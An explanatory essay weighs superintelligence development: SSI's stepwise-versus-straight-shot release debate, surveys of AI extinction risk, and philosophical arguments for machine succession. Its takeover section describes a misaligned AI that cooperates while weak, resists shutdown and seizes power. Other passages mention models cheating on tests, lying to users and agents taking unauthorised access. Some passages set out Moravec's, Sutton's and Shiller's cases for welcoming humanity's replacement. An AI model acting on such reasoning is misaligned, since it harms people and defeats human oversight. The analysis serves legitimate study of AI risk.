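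Most of this disagreement is about facts: how much releases help rivals, how often commercial pressure overrides caution, how well institutions adapt, and the value of *s*. Nobody has measured any of these well, and even good measurements would leave two questions open. One is whether it is fair to expose the public to small failures, as stepwise release does, so that developers can avoid a large one. The other is whether people who will live with a technology are entitled to see it coming, even if seeing it would not change the outcome.

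The case for going by steps looks stronger at present. SSI does little to slow the race by releasing nothing, because its larger competitors keep releasing models, and people outside the company get no experience with its designs. The case would be weaker if those competitors agreed to stop, or if the faults that matter turned out to appear only at the highest levels of capability.

### How Sutskever's view has shifted

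When Patel asked whether SSI still planned a straight shot to superintelligence, Sutskever answered "Maybe." He saw merit in avoiding day-to-day competition but gave two reasons why SSI might change course. The first was that superintelligence might take a long time. He estimated that a system that learns as well as a person, and then surpasses people, was 5 to 20 years away. The second was that he saw a lot of value in having the most powerful AI out in the world, where people could see it.

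He thinks that even most people who work on AI cannot picture its future power. He says reading an essay about what AI will do is nothing like watching an AI do it, just as a young person can discuss being old and frail without grasping what it is like. So he now places more importance on deploying AI "incrementally and in advance" than he did the previous year, and he said this change might affect the company's plans. He predicted that as AI came to feel powerful, developers would become much more paranoid about safety and governments would want to act. The pauses and bills of 2026 fit that prediction fairly well, although a failed test did as much to prompt them as any product.

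Sutskever also said that any plan, including a straight shot, would involve a gradual release, and that the question is what to release first. He imagines an unfinished system, something like a superintelligent fifteen-year-old, eager and ignorant, that learns to be a programmer or a doctor on the job.

This answers part of the objection about one large step but makes another part worse. If a system keeps learning after its release, tests done beforehand cover only the system as it was on the first day. Patel pointed out that copies of such a system could learn every job in the economy at once and pool what they had learned, which human workers cannot do. The result might be superintelligent in effect even if no copy worked on AI research. In that case, a cautious first release would be the step to superintelligence, and a developer would need to be able to halt the learning as well as the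 sales.

SSI has since grown much larger but has said little more about its plan. On 27 July 2026 NVIDIA (2026) announced an investment and a long-term partnership that would raise SSI's computing power about tenfold. eWeek's *Nvidia Invests Reported $5B in Ilya Sutskever's SSI* (2026) put the reported stake at $5 billion. Sutskever said in an accompanying statement, quoted in Russian in The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*, that the laboratory's research focuses on overlooked aspects of how the human brain works.

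A month later, Globes reported that Gavin Baker, whose fund has invested in SSI, expected the company to launch its first language model within days. Unnamed experts told the paper that the model could update its own weights while reading a document, which would match the kind of learning Sutskever had described. Sutskever said nothing, and the launch remains unconfirmed. If SSI sells a language model that is not superintelligent, it will have given up the straight shot its founders first described.

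### Aiming at superintelligence and merely foreseeing it

Some developers say they want AGI and merely expect superintelligence to follow. Whether that makes them less responsible than SSI depends partly on the distinction between intending an outcome and only foreseeing it. The doctrine of double effect, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence, holds that it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as an end or as a means. The good achieved must still be enough to justify the harm. In the usual example, one pilot bombs an arms factory knowing the explosion will kill people nearby, and another kills the same number of people to terrify the rest into surrender. Many people judge the second pilot more harshly.

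The doctrine helps the developer of AGI less than the developer might hope. SSI wants a *safe* superintelligence, so it does not intend the harm in question, which is loss of human control or extinction. That harm would be an unintended side effect for both developers, so both would have to show that the benefits justify the risk.

It also matters who takes the later step. A developer may foresee that thieves will steal its AGI or competitors will copy it and go further. But if the developer itself would use the AGI to build a superintelligence, that is a decision it has yet to make, and people cannot excuse their own future decisions as side effects of their present ones.

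Many philosophers give intention less weight even in the clear cases. Henry Sidgwick thought that, for exact moral or legal discussion, people intend every consequence they foresee as certain or probable. English courts accept a narrower version of this view. Since *R v Woollin* (1998), a jury may find that a defendant intended a death he knew was virtually certain, as when someone blows up an aircraft in flight to collect insurance on the cargo. T. M. Scanlon argues that whether an act is permissible usually depends on the reasons for and against it, and that intentions mostly reveal something about the person who acts. On any of these views, an AGI developer that is nearly sure superintelligence will follow should be judged much like one that aims at it. A developer that thinks superintelligence merely possible has a better defence, but only because the probability is lower.

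A developer's aims still help predict what it will do. If someone invented a reliable way to get the benefits of AGI and stop there, a developer that foresaw superintelligence but did not aim at it should be relieved and willing to pay for the method, whereas one that aimed at superintelligence would carry on. Outsiders cannot directly observe a company's aims, and its officers may disagree about them, but outsiders can see whether the company spends money on ways to stop.

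What an AI is built to care about can matter more than how capable its makers aim to make it. Sutskever wants AI that is "robustly aligned to care about sentient life specifically", partly because he expects the AI to be sentient itself and thinks care for all sentient beings may be easier to instil than care for humans alone. Patel objected that AIs would eventually make up most sentient beings, with humans a very small fraction. A system that did exactly what its makers intended might then give people's interests low priority. Sutskever conceded that care for sentient life might not be the best criterion, and said it would help if someone could cap the power of the strongest systems. OpenAI proposed a cap of its own a year later.

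### Steps in public and a straight line inside

A developer can release its models one at a time and still take the largest steps in private. An AI system that speeds up AI research does so on the developer's own computers, without customers having to use it. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace depended partly on unreleased models. thezvi noted that Anthropic amended its share prospectus in early November to warn that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic acceleration attributable to AI. Users of its public products would have had no direct way to tell whether it was close to doing so.

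Faster research also widens the gap between private and public models, even if the delay before release stays the same. Suppose a developer always releases a model six months after it starts using it internally. If research then runs twice as fast, the developer makes what used to be a year's progress in those six months. The public still sees releases at the usual intervals, so their timing doesn't reveal the wider gap.

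Holding a model back for safety can widen the gap too, unless the developer also restricts its use inside the company. *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, published by Israel National News, takes the fuller version of Jain's statement about GPT-6.1 Astra from CNBC. She said OpenAI wants development to be safe inside the company as well, "But when we ship it to users," the bar is "extremely high". This suggests a lower standard for employees than for users. That makes sense for preventing misuse, because there are fewer employees and the company knows who they are. But it makes less sense for preventing the model from escaping control, since a model used for research may work close to the code that trains its successors and the tools that monitor it.

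OpenAI has treated internal work as potentially harmful. It paused some work on Astra in August to add stricter safeguards, and its September pause covered training. Anthropic has introduced a waiting period before internal use. Sutskever, whose plan is the most direct, says the industry has locked itself into the idea of self-improving AI when there is something better to build. If SSI follows his advice, it may rely less on recursive self-improvement than competitors that are going by steps.

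Outside evaluators who work within a company can make up for some of the missing scrutiny. In *AI #197*, thezvi reported in December that OpenAI was allowing "at least some form" of them. They can examine a model months before other outsiders see it, and warn the company or the government if it looks dangerous. But schools, employers and courts cannot use an evaluator's confidential report to prepare for a system, so they get the time to adapt that a stepwise developer promises only for the models it releases.

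## How likely researchers think it is that people will be displaced

Displacement by AI can mean that AI kills everyone, that it leaves people alive but permanently unable to decide their own future, or that it takes over their work while they stay in charge. Researchers often give a single estimate for the first two combined, which newspapers then report as the chance of extinction.

People can suffer one of these losses without the others. Retired people have mostly lost their economic role but still vote. A conquered people whose rulers need its labour has an economic role but no control over its future. But one loss can lead to another. One of the two main arguments begins with a machine taking power, and the other begins with employers and governments gradually ceasing to need people.

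### How a misaligned system could take power

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) give the best-known version of the takeover argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They claim a superintelligence made with "anything remotely like current techniques" would cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), also from MIRI, sets out much of the same reasoning.

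Training can adjust trillions of numbers inside a model, but nobody knows how to set them by hand to give the model a chosen goal. Many different goals could produce the same good results in training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to natural selection, which favored humans who had more descendants, yet humans invented contraception.

A system with an unintended goal would usually have reasons to acquire resources and to stop people from switching it off, because it could achieve little otherwise. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. The system would do best to cooperate while it was weak, but it would have no reason to share control once it was strong enough to win a conflict with people. Scher and colleagues think it could then cause human extinction, either deliberately, because living people might build a rival AI, or as a side effect of plans that did not require anyone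 to survive.

Some evidence supports the early steps of the argument. Scher and colleagues point out that current models cheat on tests and lie to users despite their developers' efforts. This shows that training does not reliably produce the intended behaviour, but not that it produces goals incompatible with human survival, since a system with slightly wrong goals might still care about people. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people flourish in very few possible futures, so a powerful system with even slightly wrong goals would bring about a different one. No experiment on present models can settle whether they are right, and this is the least secure step in the argument.

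Critics also doubt that software could kill everyone. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project suggests that a much smarter AI could trick a person into making and releasing a virus, and Soares suggests that it could use an automated laboratory. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, answers that biological assembly depends on sequence, temperature and order, and that one misplaced piece ruins the result. If it were easy, he says, drug design would be too. His objection is a good reason to doubt that a clever design is enough. It is weaker against a system far better at biology than he is, but answering every practical difficulty by imagining a cleverer machine doesn't provide evidence that the difficulty can be overcome.

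### How people could lose control without a takeover

Jan Kulveit, David Krueger and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control even if no AI tried to seize it. Governments and markets serve people partly because they need people. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can strike, desert or leak. Firms need workers, who spend their wages on things they want. Culture changes through people who talk to one another and copy what they like.

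AI that does the work more cheaply weakens each of these ties. A government that raises most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to fear its citizens, much like one that gets most of its revenue from oil. Firms sell to whoever has money, and fewer people would have much. The effects reinforce one another, since companies that no longer depend on staff can use their wealth to oppose laws that would protect them. This can happen without anyone planning it, as each manager or minister hands over one more decision because the AI is cheaper or a competitor has already done it. Krueger made the same point in the Los Angeles Times, in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), noting that people already delegate even decisions about whom to kill in war.

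Alignment in the ordinary sense would not prevent this outcome, because people as a whole could lose influence even if every system did exactly what its owner wanted. The argument assumes only that AI outcompetes people at most work, not that it is superintelligent.

One objection is that people would see the change coming while they still had votes, and could tax AI companies or reserve some decisions for themselves. Democracies already support many citizens with little economic leverage, including pensioners and severely disabled people. But most voters in these democracies work or expect to need the same support, and no country has tried this with nearly everyone dependent. The pressure Kulveit and colleagues identify is real, but it is much harder to say whether it would end in permanent disempowerment or in a long political fight that people sometimes win.

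### What AI researchers told AI Impacts

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of surveys. It contacts people who have published at leading AI venues, so its respondents know AI research but may not have studied its dangers.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the third survey, conducted in October 2023 with 2,778 respondents. AI Impacts asked some of them for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

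AI Impacts collected answers for the fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report, says that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. It gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the same general question.

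The table also draws on *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) for the first survey and AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* for the second. The third column is about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Answers collected | Respondents | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence by | Median risk, and of what |
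|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5%, an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 5%, an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5%, extinction or severe disempowerment |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 10%, extinction or severe disempowerment |

The median doubled from 5% to 10% between the last two surveys, but the mean changed by only about two percentage points. People tend to estimate probabilities in round numbers, so a fairly small shift in opinion can double the median. Combining the three versions of the question gives a better summary of the fourth survey. Of the 1,489 people who answered, 51% gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least a 25% chance.

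Respondents worried more about misinformation and manipulation than about extinction. When AI Impacts asked about the next thirty years, 83% had substantial or extreme concern about AI making false information easier to spread and 77% about large-scale manipulation of public opinion, compared with 46% about powerful AI with badly chosen goals. They also disagreed about the right pace. About a third would have been most optimistic with faster progress and another third with slower progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Opinion may have changed since 2024, or people may answer differently when asked whether to stop development than when asked what would make them optimistic.

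In these surveys, people losing their economic role looks much more likely than extinction, although AI Impacts asked for dates rather than a single probability. In 2024 respondents gave an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply by 2042. Other respondents, asked when machines could take over every *occupation*, gave 2098. An occupation consists of tasks, so the dates should be close, and the 56-year gap shows how unsettled these beliefs are. Both questions also concern what machines could do, and customers and governments might still prefer people in some jobs long after machines can do them.

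### How wording changes the answer

In 2023 AI Impacts asked another group a narrower version of the extinction question, about the chance that human *inability to control* AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment. This should have produced a lower estimate, since misuse and war can cause the same outcomes, but the median was 10%, twice that of the general question. Reading about loss of control evidently made it easier to imagine, or made some respondents think harder about it.

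Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported the complaint that such questions encourage people to see AI as an existential threat. Grace defends the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, partly by arguing that several versions of the question gave similar medians, though these ranged from 5% to 10%. The results are consistent enough to show that many researchers take the risk seriously, but not to choose between policies that depend on the exact figure. Another research team got a median of 2% with somewhat different wording.

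Estimates depend even more on how the outcome is defined. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts put the chance of catastrophic harm over the next five years at 10% without further safeguards. This measures a different outcome from the AI Impacts result, though the two sound similar. The experts counted harm as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a severe hurricane can do that much financial damage.

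The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to improve predictions, at first reported some answers from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel as probabilities, but it had asked experts what share of the panel would later agree that a given scenario best described AI progress. A discussion under *Introducing LEAP* recounts that FRI later restored the original wording, in which the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say in 2030 that events most resemble the "rapid" scenario. An expert could expect 23% of colleagues to choose that scenario and still think it has almost no chance of being the majority's choice.

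Extinction and disempowerment should be separate questions for the same reason. Writing *E* for extinction and *C* for permanent loss of control without extinction, the usual question measures

*P*(*E* or *C*) = *P*(*E*) + *P*(*C*).

When a question combines extinction and loss of control, an answer of 10% could mean a 9% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of lost control, or the reverse. In April 2023, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, gave separate estimates for different outcomes. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, the chance that most humans would die within ten years of the building of powerful AI at 20%, and the chance that humanity would irreversibly ruin its future within those ten years at 46%. Lists of famous people's estimates usually include only the 46%.

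### Who answers, and how to average them

About 85% of the researchers AI Impacts invited to its survey in 2023, and about 90% in 2024, did not take part. When Grace (2024) presented the 2023 results in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a reader objected that researchers with little interest in AI risk may have ignored the invitation. AI Impacts found that most groups it could distinguish had responded at similar rates, but it could only compare invitees by things it knew about them, such as where they work, and not by their opinions.

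A worst case shows how much this could matter. The 1,489 researchers who answered the extinction questions in 2024 are about 7.5% of the addresses on the list. If only a quarter of the others would have given at least a 10% chance, then the share of all invitees who would do so is

0.075 × 51% + 0.925 × 25% ≈ 27%,

about half the published figure. Nobody has evidence that non-respondents are that much calmer. Selection could also run the other way, because, as Portfolio notes, researchers at the leading AI companies publish less than they used to and AI Impacts probably reached too few of them.

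Self-selected samples are less reliable. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* found that the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk arrived with a mean estimate of 50.5%. In a February 2026 poll of 59 leaders and thinkers from the existential-risk community, the median for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. These people have thought about the question more than most, but many also chose their work because they were already worried about the risk. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports on a poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts by the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers put the risk before 2050 at 60–80%, others called the evidence very weak, and a third group thought nobody knows enough to estimate it.

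The gap between median and mean reflects this kind of spread. Suppose ten researchers answer 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 10, 15, 40 and 80%. Their median is 5%, since it ignores how extreme the extreme answers are, and their mean is 16.4%, most of it from the last two people. Some forecasters prefer to average the odds geometrically:

*o* = [ ∏ *p*ᵢ / (1 − *p*ᵢ) ]^(1/*n*), and then *p* = *o* / (1 + *o*).

For the same ten people this gives about 7.7%. The method fails if anyone answers zero, because one zero makes the whole product zero. In 2022, a quarter of the respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero. None of these averages is the correct one. The median describes a typical researcher. The mean is a reasonable guess at the risk for someone who has no idea which of the ten to believe, but it depends heavily on whether the most worried people answered the survey.

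### Superforecasters and the reasons experts disagree

In 2022 FRI ran a tournament that brought AI experts together with superforecasters, people with excellent records of forecasting short-range political and economic questions. After months of exchanging arguments, the median AI expert put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and about 2%. Excluding seven people who answered zero, the middle 90% of extinction estimates ran from less than one in a million to 37%. The months of argument hardly narrowed the gap between the two groups, so ignorance of each other's arguments is unlikely to fully explain it.

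Superforecasters have a better general record than the experts, but not on AI. They gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' early accuracy with their estimates of existential risk and found no clear relationship, so the results so far do not support either the higher or the lower estimates.

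FRI has continued its polling with a standing panel, and in late spring 2026 it asked again about an AI disaster that would kill at least a tenth of the world's population. Bloomberg, in an article published in Greek by Insider.gr, calls FRI's polling the best effort it knows of. It concludes that AI will "probably not" kill everyone, but that the odds remain worryingly high. Portfolio notes that the panel's median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading laboratories do, and that the public expects even less.

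Severin Field, in *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), surveyed 111 AI experts about particular arguments. They fell into two clusters, those who see AI as a tool they can control and those who see it as an agent they may be unable to control. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least worried participants knew least about such ideas. Field concludes that safety researchers should explain their concepts better. Another possible explanation is that people who find the subject implausible don't learn its vocabulary. 78% of the sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so the two groups disagree more about how bad the problem is than about whether to study it.

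### What individual researchers have said

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, publicly resigned from Anthropic. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces his claim that AI developers sincerely think their work could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that executives express more fear in private than in the press. Coxon did not say how likely his colleagues think this is, but Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. The Los Angeles Times quotes Hubinger correctly in its article, but its summary says "this decade", which would end about six years earlier.

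When the BBC asked Geoffrey Hinton about a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade, he called it "not an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He also said "Nobody knows how to estimate it", which the headlines mostly left out. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research published with twelve current and former AI laboratory employees. Palisade found them through its own contacts and concedes that they are not a representative sample. One of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, called his own estimate "ridiculously high" in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

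The older figures in the table come from Scher and colleagues and from *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which warns that people mean different things by "doom".

| Who | When | Outcome | Chance | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | September 2026 | AI kills all humans within a decade | 10% "not unreasonable" | International Business Times |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | Human extinction within the next decade | Over 10% | Los Angeles Times |
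| Neel Nanda | 2026 | Human extinction | At least 10% | The Jerusalem Post |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind | 2026 | Human extinction | About half | SMARTmania |
| Yoshua Bengio | 2023 | AI "turns out catastrophic" | 20% | Scher and colleagues |
| Dario Amodei | 2023 | Something goes catastrophically wrong at the scale of civilisation | 10–25% | Scher and colleagues |
| Yann LeCun | By 2025 | "Doom", with no fixed definition | Under 0.01% | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |

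Hubinger's figure is similar to the one from AI Impacts but much more alarming, because it covers only extinction and only about ten years. Amodei's is hard to compare with either, since a civilisation can recover from a catastrophe. Christiano gave no new number in September, but *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

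Some people suspect that company employees who warn about AI are advertising how powerful their products are. This doesn't fit Coxon very well, since he left his job to give his warning, and it doesn't fit Hinton, who left Google in 2023. But the employees who speak up are mostly those with something alarming to say. Mary Phuong of DeepMind, another of Palisade's interviewees, told viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her.

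### The case that such fears are misplaced

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks the takeover argument wrongly assumes that intelligence brings a desire for power, when many of the most intelligent people have no interest in ruling anyone. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that humans seek dominance because they evolved as social primates competing for mates and status. They argue that an AI has no such history, so it would want power only if its designers built that desire into it.

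This argument answers the fear of resentful robots found in films, but it is weaker against instrumental convergence, which does not assume that a system wants power for its own sake. A system told to finish a calculation has a reason to keep its computers running, whatever its origin. LeCun's better reply is that engineers can build limits into a system's objectives and test them as they go, as they did with jet engines. The disagreement is then about whether developers know how to build such limits and whether early tests would reveal the faults that matter.

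Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give the most developed sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing a method, making useful products with it, and getting organisations to adopt them. Invention may be fast, but factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, and hospitals and power companies have good reasons to be slower. If AI spreads that slowly, people will find faults and write rules as it spreads.

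Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that intelligence is not the same as power. An AI could cause a catastrophe by following an instruction too literally only if people had given it the power to do so, and nobody would give that power to a system that had misread instructions on smaller tasks such as booking travel. Even a very capable system would still face locked accounts, human approvals and other defences, many of which would also use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that the risk is zero. They want governments to make society more resilient to many kinds of failure, and they worry that attempts to prevent one speculative failure would concentrate power in a few hands.

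In the attack on Hugging Face, the agents obtained access that no cautious manager had decided to grant them, which counts against the assumption that AI gets power only when people hand it over. But OpenAI did contain the agents, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect after a serious but ordinary security failure. Their argument also depends on AI research not speeding up too much, because AI companies can adopt AI in their own work without waiting for slower institutions such as hospitals.

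Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects to the form of the extinction claim, telling Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable or they resemble religious arguments. Extinction, the final step in the argument, cannot be usefully tested, but several earlier steps can. The argument that AI would take over would be much weaker if developers found a training method that reliably gave models the intended goals, or if more capable models became steadily easier to monitor. Supporters of the argument would be more persuasive if they said in advance how much such findings would lower their estimates.

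Most AI researchers may not think about extinction very often. Portfolio mentions a survey of more than 4,000 of them in which 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open-ended question. This is consistent with AI Impacts, since a researcher can think a disaster has a 10% chance and still worry more about deepfakes, which already exist. But it shows that the probability researchers give when asked directly may not be a belief they act on.

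### How much weight the numbers can bear

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire from the many houses that have burned, and astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike from orbits and craters. For extinction from AI, there are no past cases to count and no accepted theory to calculate from. That leaves personal judgment, which people can trust if the forecaster has been right about similar questions before, but no similar questions have known answers.

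Waiting will also do little to show which forecasts are better. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to compare them, and survival is only weak evidence. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance of extinction by 2050 and another gives 20%. If humanity survives to 2050, the first will have given that outcome a probability of 0.99 and the second 0.80, so survival favours the first by a ratio of only about 1.24. Someone who trusted the two equally beforehand should then be about 55% confident in the first.

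Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among human experts. The models learned from text in which 10% is the number people keep quoting, so their answers are best seen as a measure of what has been written. Some of the human experts may also be repeating what they have read, and agreement among people who read the same surveys is a weak check on their estimates.

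None of this supports treating the risk as zero. In 1946 nobody could calculate how often nuclear powers go to war, but it would have been foolish to conclude that there was no danger. LeCun's estimate of less than 0.01% needs as much support as Irving's estimate of one half, and there are no precedents to support either. LeCun's is also the more confident claim, because it requires near certainty that every route to disaster will fail. The surveys show that concern about extinction or permanent disempowerment is common among people who publish AI research and that few of them can rule it out, but they cannot show whether 2% or 20% is nearer the truth.

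Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have a somewhat better basis, since researchers can watch the trend. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an old pattern in which forecasters consistently put AGI about 15 to 25 years away. The AI Impacts surveys have not followed this pattern, because respondents moved the expected date earlier. Their forecast wait for high-level machine intelligence fell from 45 years in the 2016 survey to 18 in the 2024 one.

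### Estimates for superintelligence in particular

Most of these figures concern "advanced AI" or "future AI advances", and hardly any survey asks what would happen if someone built a superintelligence. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) is an early, partial exception. It asked experts when they expected high-level machine intelligence and how soon superintelligence would follow, and the typical answer to the second question was within thirty years. But the experts' estimate of about a one in three chance of a bad or extremely bad result was about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, half of the respondents thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was unlikely to be broadly correct, so many may have answered the question about outcomes without superintelligence in mind.

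People deciding whether to build superintelligence need the risk *if* it exists. Let *S* be the event that someone builds it and *D* a disaster such as extinction or permanent loss of control. Then

*P*(*D*) = *P*(*D* | *S*) · *P*(*S*) + *P*(*D* | not *S*) · (1 − *P*(*S*)).

If a researcher answers 10% overall, thinks superintelligence has an even chance of being built, and sees a 2% risk from AI without it, they must put the risk from superintelligence at 18%. Two people who both answer 5% can disagree even more. One may think superintelligence will probably never be built but would carry a 50% risk if it were. The other may be sure it will be built and put the risk at 5%. A survey would record the same answer for both, even though they would have very different reasons to support or oppose an attempt to build superintelligence.

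## Whether being succeeded by machines would be a loss

A high probability of displacement counts against building superintelligence only if displacement is bad. Most people assume it is, but several AI researchers and philosophers defend succession, in which AI takes over from humanity as the main bearer of civilisation. Some of them would accept human extinction as part of it.

### Machines as heirs

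In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described AI systems as humanity's children and predicted a "postbiological" world in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He argued that people already kept much of their culture outside their genes, in libraries and computers, but still had to maintain it themselves. Once machines could maintain and improve themselves, culture could pass from one generation of machines to the next without humans.

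About ten years later, in a preview of his book *Robot*, Moravec wrote that robots could "displace us from existence" rather quickly. This alarmed him less than it did many others, because he saw the robots as "ourselves in more potent form". He thought people should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". "Tame" superintelligences might first look after people in a comfortable retirement, but he expected the future to belong to the "wild" ones.

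In *After Life* (1989), an article he adapted from *Mind Children*, Moravec himself called the thought of being upstaged by our artificial progeny "disappointing" and looked for ways people could become "full, unfettered players". He doubted that genetic engineering would be enough, since protein is fragile away from Earth and neurons are slow. His alternative was to move human minds into machines. If that worked, and the people who moved remained the same people, the machines would not be replacing anyone.

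The weak point in Moravec's case for bowing out is the comparison of machines to children. Unlike machines, children do not normally cause their parents' deaths, and they develop as their parents did, which gives parents excellent grounds for thinking that their children are conscious.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by reward), thinks succession to AI or AI-augmented people is inevitable. He gave Patel a four-step argument for this.

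1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant point of view.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

The first step is true, but states without a common ruler have agreed to stop making the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The fourth step is plausible when the gap in intelligence is very large, though the most intelligent people seldom rule human societies. Even if all four steps hold, they show only that succession will happen, not whether we should welcome it. Sutton told Patel that some versions of it would be bad. That is hard to reconcile with NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, which quotes him calling the creation of superintelligent agents an "unalloyed good".

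Sutton welcomes succession for two reasons. He thinks it would be one of the great transitions in the history of the universe, from things that replicate to things that minds design, and he thinks the current state of the world is "pretty bad", which makes him open to change. Patel replied that many Russians before 1917 also had good reason to want change, and that they should have asked which change. Sutton accepted part of this and said that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". In the abstract of his February 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, he urges people to embrace AI "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

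Daniel Faggella, who runs a market-research company specialising in AI, adds the condition that the successor be worthy. On the page for his podcast episode *Building an AGI to Play the Longest Games*, he describes "worthy successors" as intelligences that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". An AI could be powerful enough to seize the future without deserving it, so his view does not support simply building the most capable system possible. When Wright (2026) interviewed him in January, they discussed whether AI sentience matters and which kinds of succession to avoid.

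### Shiller's argument for replacing humanity

The most careful argument comes from the philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). Its premises are roughly these.

1. People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness.
2. They will be able to leave out human failings such as cruelty, unreasonable desires and the decline of the body with age.
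3. Artificial beings could therefore have much better lives than humans, and could use resources more efficiently.
4. If people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should, even if this changes who those generations are.

Shiller concludes that, once all this is possible, people should "engineer the extinction of the human race" and devote its resources to artificial beings.

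Shiller supports the fourth premise with a puzzle about climate change. Environmental policy affects where people live and whom they meet, so it also affects which children are born. Someone who suffers from a hotter climate in 2200 might never have existed under a cleaner policy, so they cannot complain that pollution made them worse off. Most people still think it wrong to get rich by leaving future generations a worse world. He argues that our duty not to do this cannot be owed to particular individuals, so it must be a duty to choose the future with more well-being over the one with less. If so, the duty should apply to improving the future as well as to not spoiling it.

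He is much less radical about method. He rules out force and suicide, and imagines each human generation being much smaller than the last. Anyone who wanted children could have them, and a few small human communities might remain for the sake of diversity. He calls replacement "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species", but doesn't claim that it is obligatory. He also accepts that readers who find the conclusion absurd may take the argument as proof that one of its premises is false.

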